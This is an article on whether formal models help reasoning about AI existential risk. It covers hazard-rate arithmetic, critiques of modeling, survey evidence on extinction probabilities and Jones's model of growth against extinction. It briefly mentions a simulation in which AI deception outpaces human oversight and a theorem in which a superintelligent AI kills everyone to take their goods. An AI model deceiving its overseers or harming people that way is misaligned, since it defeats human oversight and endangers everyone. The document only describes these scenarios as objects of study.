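# Does Formal Modeling Improve Reasoning About AI Catastrophe?

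## What a formal model is and what is claimed for it

A formal model is a set of assumptions written precisely enough that anyone can derive the same conclusions from them. Economists use such models to study growth, and epidemiologists to study outbreaks. In recent years a few researchers have also built them to study whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into these catastrophe models. Defenders hold that writing the models down improves thinking anyway, while critics reply that it makes guesswork look scientific.

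In May 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk that the people most worried about AI had no mathematical model to show. According to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum thread that quotes the conversation, he had asked many well-informed people for a model of how the world would end and concluded that, after some 20 years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done". He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, where a doubter can look at a model, dislike it, and check it against data. Cowen addressed the complaint to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and to others of his view, who tended to publish very long online essays that pile one argument on another. He also argued that the worriers were too willing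 to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk far from certain, according to the episode description that Cowen (2023) reposted on his blog in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*.

Some models already existed, and the first replies pointed to them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had broken the danger into a chain of steps and given each a probability. A participant in the thread on Cowen's challenge named his work but doubted that Cowen would like it, because it was simple and conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe follows only if every step comes true. Ajeya Cotra had modeled when transformative AI might arrive, and Tom Davidson had modeled how fast it might then improve, though neither model includes human deaths. Another participant had written a small simulation in which alignment (how far AI systems pursue the aims that people intend) improves at first, then collapses once the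 systems' skill at deception exceeds the human capacity for oversight. This participant sent it to Cowen and reported that he called it cool but not actual evidence. Someone else opened a betting market on whether Cowen would publicly concede, by 15 October 2023, that a model existed.

Cowen's statement was false if any explicit chain of reasoning with numbers counts as a model. It was closer to true if a model must include actors who have incentives and respond to each other, as economists usually require, or if it needs data that could count against it.

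Cowen's own profession, economics, had little to show either. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, made that point in the 2026 Giblin lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He said economists' tools suit marginal changes, risks that can be priced, and losses that countries recover from, such as recessions or wartime bombing, whereas extinction has no recovery phase to study. Leigh still cited economic models that set AI-driven growth against the chance of extinction, by Charles Jones, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, and by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, all published in 2024 or later. Cowen's 2023 claim that there was "not a single model" is therefore no longer true, whether or not it was accurate then.

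### Parameters, structure and results

A toy example is enough to show the parts of a model. Suppose that AI systems able to cause an existential catastrophe come into use, that every year from then on carries the same chance *h* of one, and that after *T* years engineers find a lasting fix and the danger ends. The number *h* is a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through all *T* years with that probability multiplied by itself *T* times. The cumulative probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

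$$P = 1-(1-h)^T$$

If the hazard rate is 1% a year for 40 dangerous years, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^40, or about 0.67, so *P* is about 33%. Adding up the 1% for each year would give 40%, which is too high because each later year poses a risk only if the world has survived the earlier ones. The gap widens with time, and over a century the sum reaches 100% while the formula gives 63%.

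Here *h* and *T* are parameters, numbers that the modeler supplies. The structural assumptions are the choices about what the model contains and how its parts connect. This model assumes that the hazard is the same every year, that the danger stops all at once, and that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. A modeler can change the structure but keep the starting hazard at 1%. If the hazard then shrinks each year by a twentieth of its value, perhaps because safety techniques improve, the cumulative probability after 40 years is 16% instead of 33%, and it never passes 18%, however long the technology stays in use.

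The 33% is a point estimate, a single number given as the model's answer, and it is only as reliable as the 1% and the 40 years used to calculate it. Comparing the constant hazard with the shrinking one gives a conclusion that depends less on exact inputs. If the hazard stays constant at any value above zero and the dangerous period never ends, the cumulative probability climbs toward 100%. If the hazard shrinks by a fixed fraction each year, the cumulative probability levels off below 100%. Long-run survival therefore depends on whether the hazard falls, which no estimate of this year's hazard can settle. A conclusion like this, which follows from the form of a model and holds over a range of parameters, is a structural result. People who defend modeling under deep ignorance have to rely mostly on structural results, because point estimates depend on inputs they know little about.

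Even uncertainty about a parameter has consequences that are hard to see without the algebra. Suppose a modeler thinks it equally likely that AI poses no danger and that it poses a hazard of 2% a year. Her average hazard is still 1%, but her probability of catastrophe over 40 years is 28% rather than 33%, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that no risk accumulates.

### The four claims

Joshua Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies, has made the best-known general case for the first claim, that models expose assumptions. In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model. Usually the model is implicit, meaning its assumptions are hidden and nobody has tested whether they are consistent or worked out what they imply. For Epstein, the only choice about models is "whether to build explicit ones".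 Modelers can rerun an explicit model across a wide range of parameters to learn which of them matter, a method called sensitivity analysis. He does not see how anyone could do that with an implicit model.

The toy formula illustrates Epstein's point. Halving the yearly hazard to 0.5% lowers the 33% risk to about 18%, and so does halving the dangerous period to 20 years. Someone who thinks only about making each year safer would miss that shortening the period helps just as much, which the formula makes easy to see. Epstein shows that an explicit model is easier to criticize than an implicit one, but his argument leaves out that a written model can also be a poorer version of what its author believes. Critics then address the model's flaws instead of the author's view.

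The second claim concerns cruxes, which are questions on which two people's disagreement depends, so that settling one would change at least one person's conclusion. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) write in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* that people on each side of the AI risk debate tend to interpret the evidence inside a framework that the other side does not share. They think a shared model can overcome this. Their precedent is a dispute over what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California, where environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies had been at an impasse for decades. By their account, a model turned the discussion toward specific assumptions, objectives and options, 20 of the 22 organizations agreed on one plan, and the state legislature passed it into law almost unanimously.

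That is an impressive story, but the people telling it, who say they saw such cases first-hand, also recommend the commercial software in which they model. They do not say what the negotiators would have agreed on without it. The parallel with AI is also loose, for a reason found in their own article. In an exercise that brought together AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), the two groups still disagreed about the risk after long discussion, even though they agreed on many quantitative predictions about future AI. A general distrust of long abstract arguments seems to have divided them. Someone can accept every number in a chain of events and still think that such chains usually turn out wrong. Martin and colleagues therefore add an input for how much weight a user gives the detailed argument relative to broader considerations. The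 model then includes the source of the disagreement, which is some progress, but nobody knows how to set the weight.

Models also help people check arithmetic, as an example in Leigh's lecture shows. Economists commonly discount the future, counting a benefit next year as worth 3 to 5% less than the same benefit now. This is reasonable for streams of income. But Leigh points out that applying a 5% rate to human lives makes Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today, since 1.05 to the power of 500 is about 39 billion. Very few people who accept 5% for a road or a dam would accept that conclusion, and very few would notice without doing the calculation that it follows from applying the same rate to lives. The calculation doesn't settle which assumption to change. They might use a lower rate for everything, use a separate rate for lives, or stop discounting lives at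 all, and economists and philosophers defend each of these options.

The most ambitious claim is that models give results that intuition misses. Epstein argues that models can surprise their makers, and his most dramatic example is James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, from which physicists deduced that radio waves exist before anyone looked for them. A more modest example, the Kermack–McKendrick equations for epidemics, is closer to the models in the AI debate. An outbreak dies down once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so vaccination can stop it while some people remain unprotected. If each case would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, the share that must be immune is 1 − 1/*R*. For measles, where Leigh's lecture puts *R* at 12 to 18, the share is 92 to 94%. The exact percentage depends on *R*, but the existence of a threshold below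 100% follows from the model's structure, and it isn't obvious to someone who thinks of vaccination as protecting one patient at a time.

Epstein doesn't mind that such models are literally false. He says the best ones are "fruitfully wrong", and that a model can explain without predicting, as plate tectonics explains earthquakes without giving their dates. He lists sixteen reasons for modeling other than prediction, including bounding outcomes to plausible ranges, guiding data collection and disciplining the policy dialogue. But observers did eventually find radio waves, and epidemiologists have observed many epidemics, whereas nobody would be left to record an observation confirming a model of human extinction. Its surprising results have to be judged in another way, chiefly by whether they reappear when other people build the model differently. Leigh reports one candidate from Jones's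 work, in which very large spending on AI safety is worthwhile even for a society that gives no weight to future generations.

### What the critics say

One participant in the thread on Cowen's challenge thought he was asking for the wrong thing. So much is unknown about where AI is heading and what such systems would want that any mathematical model would be, in the economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase, a "pretense of knowledge", even less productive than arguing over whether the probability of doom is 1% or 99%. Cowen had himself invoked Hayek in a blog post on AI, warning that people who keep arguing about the distant future talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability". Some critics go further than this participant and deny that there is any evidence on which to base a probability of extinction.

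Scott Alexander replied to that post on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody can predict them. He says that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would take comfort from the lack of any track record. He argues that historical frequencies don't help either, because they give conflicting answers. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed off humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%, but on the dozen or so occasions when an intelligent species gave rise to a smarter one, the smarter one replaced it, which suggests a risk near 100%. Alexander estimates the risk of extinction at 33% and asks Cowen for his estimate.

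Against "so it will be fine" this seems to me decisive enough that no defender of modeling needs more.

A formal model is less useful as support for any particular number. Alexander holds that a person with no information about a statement should give it a 50% probability, which depends on splitting the question into yes and no. When somebody splits the future into a hundred scenarios and gives extinction one of them, he rightly objects that the split is arbitrary, but his own 50% is open to the same objection. The model's inputs remain unknown, and the equations cannot improve the modeler's judgment in choosing them.

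Other objections would apply even with better inputs. One is borrowed authority, where a simulation's output can impress readers more than the guesses that went into it, though it has no better foundation. Another is omitted structure, which is harder to detect. The toy formula does not allow for a frightening accident that makes everyone more careful, and running it for every possible value of *h* and *T* would never reveal the omission.

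A modeler can also choose assumptions that deliver the conclusion. A blogger who took up Cowen's challenge a year later gave an unusually candid example. The blogger started with the textbook model of exchange, in which consumers trade their initial goods at market prices, and made one consumer a superintelligent AI that can kill the others and take what they own before trade opens. The blogger's theorem is that the model always has an equilibrium (prices and choices at which every market clears and nobody would gain by choosing differently) in which the AI kills everybody, and that no other equilibrium leaves the AI better off. Sparing people is as good for the AI only when it would get everything it wants either way. The blogger admitted that adding the option to kill felt almost like cheating, but argued that a skeptic now has to say which assumption is wrong, either because the AI will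 lack the power to kill everyone or because people will give it goals that rule out killing. This is a fair defence of the model as a way to find where people disagree, but it concedes that the theorem is no evidence of danger. Cowen later urged AI forecasters to submit their models to peer review, which is one check on the choice of assumptions.

### Expected value and the value of a statistical life

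Most models of AI catastrophe compare a likely gain with an unlikely disaster, usually by calculating expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance that AI kills 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A policy that cut the chance to 0.9% would avert 8 million of them, a figure an analyst can compare with the policy's cost.

Leigh writes the same idea over time, in the form that economists use for social welfare:

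$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption at time *t*, *u* converts consumption into wellbeing, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. The term $S_t$ equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A depression lowers $c_t$ for some years, whereas extinction reduces all later wellbeing to zero. A constant extinction hazard of 1% a year shrinks the expected value of $S_t$ by about 1% a year, so it lowers the weight on future wellbeing much as adding one percentage point to the discount rate would.

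Calculating expected value requires probabilities. Leigh concedes that extinction falls under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can state the probabilities as an insurer would. Insurers can price a house fire, which has an annual chance of about 1 in 300, because they have data on many houses. Leigh still uses expected value because he thinks abandoning it would take away a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

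To compare deaths with money, modelers use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will pay to avert one expected death. Suppose each of 1,000 people would pay 10,000 dollars to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying. Together they would save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is 10 million dollars, about the figure used in US policy. This is an exchange rate between money and small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. Few people who would accept 10,000 dollars to run a 1-in-1,000 risk would accept 10 million to die for certain, so the figure becomes less trustworthy as the risk grows. It is convenient for studying extinction because it rests on what living people would pay for their own safety, so a modeler can use it without deciding whether people who never come to exist lose anything.

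### Three questions for each case

Defenders of modeling usually support their claims with examples of good models. A model can be good, however, without having improved anybody's reasoning, so each case needs three questions:

- What did people believe before the model and after it, and on whose word?
- Did the model cause the change, or did its builder already hold the conclusion, or did new evidence arrive at the same time?
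- Does the result survive different assumptions, about structure as well as parameters?

The simulation that a forum participant sent to Cowen does poorly on all three. The only account of Cowen's reaction comes from the simulation's builder, and nothing in that account suggests that Cowen changed his mind about the risk. The builder says alignment collapses when deception overtakes oversight, so anyone who expects oversight to keep pace has no reason to expect the collapse.

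## How people judge huge losses and tiny probabilities

The case for checking intuition with arithmetic rests on the idea that people misjudge very large losses and very small probabilities in predictable ways. The best-known error is scope insensitivity, valuing a problem nearly the same regardless of its size. If people are prone to it, their intuitions about how much an extinction risk matters are unreliable. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, the most famous of which is about birds.

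### The price of 2,000 birds

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages on behalf of people who would never visit the place but still cared about it. Economists estimate such losses with contingent valuation, a survey that asks people what they would pay for something no market sells. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Quantification* describes how researchers then multiply the average answer by the whole population, so a few dollars per household can become a claim for billions. Exxon paid a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test whether the method was accurate.

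*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey about protecting migratory waterfowl, which retellings often call seabirds, from ponds of waste oil. One of the researchers had read in a newspaper that these ponds killed more birds along a North American migration route than the Exxon Valdez had. The researchers asked separate samples of people about protecting 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average amounts people said they would pay are usually quoted as $80, $78 and $88.

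A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average by a tenth. At 80 dollars from each of about 90 million American households, the loss of 2,000 birds would be valued at 7.2 billion dollars, or 3.6 million per bird. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion experiment, which compared a program against small oil spills with one against all spills, had a similar result but attracted almost no attention.

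Exxon clearly stood to gain if the method failed, but Kevin Boyle, another member of the team, says the company put no pressure on them over which topics to study or how to study them. Boyle had first worked for the government side, until the parties agreed to trade him for one of Exxon's experts. On the government side, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, defended the national household survey they had used to value the damage.

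The most specific criticism of the bird study is that the researchers told people both the number of birds and its share of the population, described as much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2%. Someone who thinks in shares would see three small losses. Boyle raised a broader problem in a 2010 foreword to the reissued study. Each respondent saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with, whereas shoppers can compare alternatives side by side. Surveys that show people several levels of damage tend to find more sensitivity to scale, though Boyle adds that they may also overstate what people would really pay by a larger amount.

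Some economists and psychologists doubted that the surveys measured value. Daniel Kahneman thought that people were mostly expressing an attitude or buying the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, neither of which has much to do with quantity. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued in 1994 that having a number from these surveys is no better than having no number. If they are right, the bird study is weaker evidence about reasoning than its fame suggests, because a person can understand that 200,000 birds are more than 2,000 and still have no dollar figure in mind for either.

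The study changed practice anyway. In 1993 an expert panel convened by a US federal agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, cited it and called for a scope test, in which separate samples must give higher amounts for larger damage. Later surveys have had mixed results. In 1997 Richard Carson found that most surveys with separate samples had passed, but 13 years later Boyle still described sensitivity to scale as difficult to establish. Surveys therefore don't usually find total indifference to size. The amounts people offer often rise far less than in proportion to the damage, but income limits how much they can rise. Someone with an ordinary income who would pay 80 dollars for 2,000 birds could not pay 8,000 dollars for 200,000.

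### Concern that fades as deaths multiply

Respondents' own budgets matter less when researchers ask about lives saved with someone else's money. In experiments that the psychologist Paul Slovic published with David Fetherstonhaugh and others in 1997, people favored aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another task, they set the number of lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve 10 million dollars. The median was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year and about 100,000 when it killed 290,000, so they required about eleven times as many lives for the same money. Slovic compared this numbing to the way a candle seems to add less light to a bright room than to a dark one.

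Slovic also worked on a more famous experiment, in which donors gave about twice as much to one named hungry girl as to a cause described by statistics about millions. Other psychologists repeated it with roughly a thousand participants in 2023 and found no such difference. The evidence that people think in proportions doesn't depend on the original result. Someone who responds to the share of a group that dies should find extinction as alarming as any event can be, because the share is 100%.

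### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only the second would prevent all future generations from being born.

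Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave more than 2,000 people a version of this comparison between no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked the three in that order then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Those who chose the step from 80% to 100% count as finding extinction uniquely bad. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to versions in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, a reminder asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, or the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long and much happier future. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

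| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 participants. The pattern held up well in the second country, except that the effect of sterility was too small there to rule out chance.

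This differs from the bird example because the majority made no arithmetic error. With 8 billion people alive, going from no deaths to 80% dead kills 6.4 billion people, and going from 80% to everyone kills another 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only the deaths of living people should therefore choose the first step as the larger loss. The majority disagreed with Parfit about whether people who never come to exist also count, and multiplication cannot settle that.

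Schubert and colleagues think the answers partly reflect a failure to consider the future. They point out that the reminder doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad in both countries. But the reminder told participants to remember the long term and explained that extinction would leave humanity without a future, so some may simply have given the answer the researchers seemed to want. As further evidence, participants who did better on a short quiz that penalizes hasty answers more often found extinction uniquely bad, though the link was modest in Britain and weaker in the United States. Even with the long-term consequences spelled out, half of the British participants still thought the first step was worse.

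### Five percent or one in 15 million

People's estimates of the probability of extinction are more worrying than their views on how bad it would be. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months debating threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, most of all about AI.

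The institute also put the questions to 912 college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the specialists' 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates gave 2%, the superforecasters 0.38% and the specialists 3%. The three groups seem to roughly agree that the risk is a few percentage points.

The institute then asked people from the same public sample again, in a different format. It showed them ten reference events, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Participants answered by filling in X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These medians were lower than the earlier ones by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

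Commenting on the result under the institute's forum post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suggested that people see percentages in elections and odds in lotteries, so each format brings its own usual range to mind. Another suspected that the examples, especially the very rare ones, were responsible. The institute had changed the scale and the examples together, so its data cannot separate these explanations. A better experiment would vary the two factors independently, showing some people rare examples in percentages and others common examples in odds.

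Neither answer deserves much trust. The second implies that the typical respondent thinks human extinction from all causes over more than 70 years is less likely than a particular baby becoming US president. Mammal species tend to last roughly a million years, which suggests a risk more than a thousand times higher than that answer, even without nuclear weapons or AI. The 5% answer may be no better, because a scale from 0 to 100 offers few small whole numbers to someone who means "possible but very unlikely".

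Ordinary forecasting research offers little help with tiny probabilities. Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Track records do not identify the better judges either, since accuracy on short-run questions had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk in the institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among its next research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (its tournament).

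Nobody knows how much the format affects specialists' answers. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among specialists because most of them had already formed views. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since the public's answers changed by a factor of nearly a million. If specialists' estimates fell only a thousandfold, their 3% estimate for AI would become about 1 in 33,000.

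The choice of respondents and the exact question can matter as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 attendees who completed the survey both before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation, the median probability of an AI catastrophe afterwards was 70%. The question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction and assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded. People who go to such an event are also hardly typical of the public. A modeler looking for "the public's estimate" of AI risk can find 70%, 2% or 1 in 30 million.

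### Teaching people to multiply

If neglect of arithmetic were the main problem, teaching people the arithmetic should change their conclusions. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which is the closest thing to a controlled trial of whether explicit calculation improves judgment in this area.

Participants first answered without help. The median estimate of the probability of extinction within a century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, although the difference could be due to chance. The median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before preventing it became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. Another sample of Americans ranked extinction sixth among eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and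 law and order.

These answers are not very consistent. In one US sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. But 71% said the probability of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate to justify this, which implies that it should not be the highest priority. These add up to 134%, so at least 34% of the sample must have held both positions.

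The experiment randomly assigned half of its 568 American participants to spend 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected values. They practiced on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption, and 85% got at least two of three exercises right. The researchers then told them to apply the method to the questions about extinction. The trained and untrained groups had the same priorities, and the probabilities they required (20% and 22%) differed by no more than chance would explain. But the trained group's median estimate of the risk was lower, at 5% against 12%.

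This result counts against the hope that some arithmetic will make people take extinction more seriously. The training may have made participants more careful with probabilities, in which case the lower figure is an improvement. Or the example of a rare eruption may have led them to think of small numbers, as the lightning and the newborn president may have done. Coleman and colleagues allow that people may already have been doing something like the multiplication, or may not have known how to apply it to extinction. They also suggest that such priorities are fairly fixed, in which case people may change their reasons without changing their conclusion.

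To make the stakes vivid, they also asked people, before the extinction question, how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered the median probability that people required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but their priorities again did not change. Halving is also a small adjustment by the standard of expected value. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so by that standard someone who would require 20% for the city should require about 1 in 40,000 for the world.

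Both experiments show that knowing how to multiply isn't enough to judge huge losses and tiny probabilities well. However, the participants were unfamiliar with the subject and answered an online survey, and neither experiment tested a model that someone builds and debates for weeks.

### What a model can do with an unstable number

The multiplication also needs a probability, and the format effect means a survey cannot supply one. Defenders of modeling reply that a model at least shows how much the instability of survey estimates matters. In a made-up example, a government could spend $100 billion to remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the program breaks even at a risk of 1 in 80,000.

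The public's estimate of 2% is 1,600 times the threshold of 1 in 80,000, and its estimate of 1 in 30 million is 375 times below it. The survey therefore counts for or against the program depending on the answer format, and an honest analyst would have to cite both results. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 300 times the threshold, so it would have to be too high by that factor to reverse the decision. People can then make progress on whether the risk is above or below the threshold without agreeing on a number.

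This reply is good, but it depends on the modeler trying a wide enough range. Someone who takes the 2% from a report and varies it between 1% and 5% will conclude that the result is robust, and she can't tell from the equations that a different questionnaire would have produced a number 600,000 times smaller.

Averaging the two answers requires choosing a type of average. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is about 1%. The geometric average, which treats tenfold errors in either direction equally, is about 1 in 39,000. If either answer might be true, calculating expected value requires the ordinary average, which the larger answer dominates. A person who gives the 2% figure only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise thinks the risk negligible, still arrives at 1 in 5,000, which is 16 times the break-even point. Supporters of the program will see this as the structural result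 that was hard to see in the survey numbers. To a skeptic, it looks like a way for any alarming guess to decide the answer, however little credit it deserves. The calculation makes this dispute visible, but I don't think it can resolve it.

### Indifference to scale as a moral view

Calling insensitivity an error assumes that the right response grows with the numbers, which some people reject on reflection. Someone who cares that wild ducks continue to exist, but attaches no value to each duck, would see little difference between losing 0.1% and 2% of them. The zebra results fit this reading, since people were more inclined to find extinction uniquely bad for zebras than for humans.

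The claim is harder to accept for human lives, but it has had serious defenders. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that suffering does not add up across people, because each person loses only his own life and nobody experiences the total. On his view, someone who can save either one stranger or five has no duty to save the five just because there are more of them. Most philosophers reject this, partly because it seems to imply that a disaster with a million deaths is no worse than one with ten. It is easier to hold that numbers matter but that governments owe more to people who are suffering now than to people who might exist later. Coleman and colleagues say their studies did not rigorously examine this view. They also mention a precautionary rule that puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of ordinary gains, whatever the expected values. Under that rule, extinction could rank higher than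 it would if its probability were multiplied by the size of the loss.

One way to tell a considered view from a mistake is to show people both cases side by side. Someone who holds the view on reflection will still give the same answer for 2,000 birds and 200,000, and will be able to explain why. Most respondents in surveys that allow this comparison give different answers, which suggests that much of the insensitivity comes from having nothing to compare with. The preference for counting present deaths is more stable, because many people kept it after researchers described the lost future to them. An expected-value model therefore corrects a mistake when it stops someone from treating a million deaths like a thousand. But when it adds unborn generations to the total, it replaces one moral position with another, and the modeler needs a moral argument for doing so.

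## Jones's model of how much extinction risk growth is worth

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, modeled how high the probability of extinction could be before a society should turn down the growth AI might bring. His model doesn't require an estimate of that probability, so readers can compare its threshold with any survey estimate of the risk.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper, came out half a year after Cowen complained that no model existed. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). Jones thinks the benefit and the danger probably come together, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be able to kill everyone. The working paper contains a simple model of how long to run such an AI and a richer model of whether to adopt it at all.

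### How long to run the AI

In the simple model, AI raises consumption per person by a fraction *g* in every year it runs, and each of those years also carries a chance δ of killing everyone (δ is the hazard rate, the *h* of the toy formula). Society picks the number of years *T* in advance. All the growth and all the danger then arrive at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption forever. An imaginary planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing, and who counts death as zero, chooses *T* to maximize

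$$EU = e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\cdot u(c_0e^{gT})$$

where *N* is the number of people, $c_0$ is today's consumption, and ρ and *u* are the discount rate and the wellbeing function from Leigh's formula. The term $e^{-\delta T}$ is the chance of surviving all *T* years.

Suppose AI has already raised consumption to *c* and the planner is considering one more year. The extra year brings a chance δ of losing everything, which costs each person δ*u*(*c*) for every year of the future. It also raises consumption by *gc*, and since each extra unit adds *u*′(*c*) to wellbeing, each person gains *gc·u*′(*c*). The terms *N* and 1/ρ multiply both the cost and the gain, so they cancel. The planner carries on for as long as the gain covers the cost, which rearranges to

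$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}\le\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Dividing *u* by *u*′ converts wellbeing into money, and dividing by *c* converts the result into years of consumption. So *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the model, the AI should run until *v*(*c*) equals growth divided by yearly extinction risk.

Jones estimates the current value of a year of life from the value of a statistical life. If the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each remaining year is worth $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. Because six is less than 10, the planner switches the AI on and leaves it running until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption.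 If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is 5, and the planner never switches it on. Jones calls the 1% and 2% risks "completely made up".

How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on a parameter that economists call risk aversion, or gamma (γ), which sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Jones uses the standard function

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

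which becomes $\bar u+\log c$ when gamma is 1. To someone twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. The constant $\bar u$ makes life better than death, and Jones picks it so that a year of life is worth 6 today whatever the gamma.

If *c* is consumption relative to today's and gamma is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log *c*. It reaches 10 when log *c* is 4, or when consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% growth a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 33%, as in the toy example. If gamma is 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

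| Gamma | Consumption grows by a factor of | Years of AI | Chance of extinction accepted | Most it can be, for any *g* and δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% | 63% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 2.9% |

The last column follows from Jones's formulas with a little algebra, because the total risk that the planner accepts depends only on the ratio of growth to yearly risk. When gamma is 1, halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% makes the planner run the AI for 140 years instead of 40, which raises the total chance of extinction from 33% to 50%. The total approaches 63% as the yearly risk shrinks toward zero. A safer technology therefore makes extinction more likely, because the planner runs it for so much longer to get more growth. When gamma is 2, the total stays below 5.5% whatever the growth rate and yearly risk. This result is fully structural, though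 it still assumes that a year of life is worth 6 today.

By his own account, Jones learned something from the model. According to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he started with back-of-the-envelope math out of curiosity and was surprised that people with log preferences (gamma of 1) would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption.

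Jones's equations show how sharply the acceptable risk depends on gamma. Raising gamma from 1 to 2 cuts that risk by a factor of eight, and most people have never heard of the disagreement over which value is right. A skeptic can answer that anyone could have said, without equations, that people who don't care much about getting richer won't stake their lives on it, but that doesn't tell us how much the acceptable risk changes.

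### A ceiling on wellbeing

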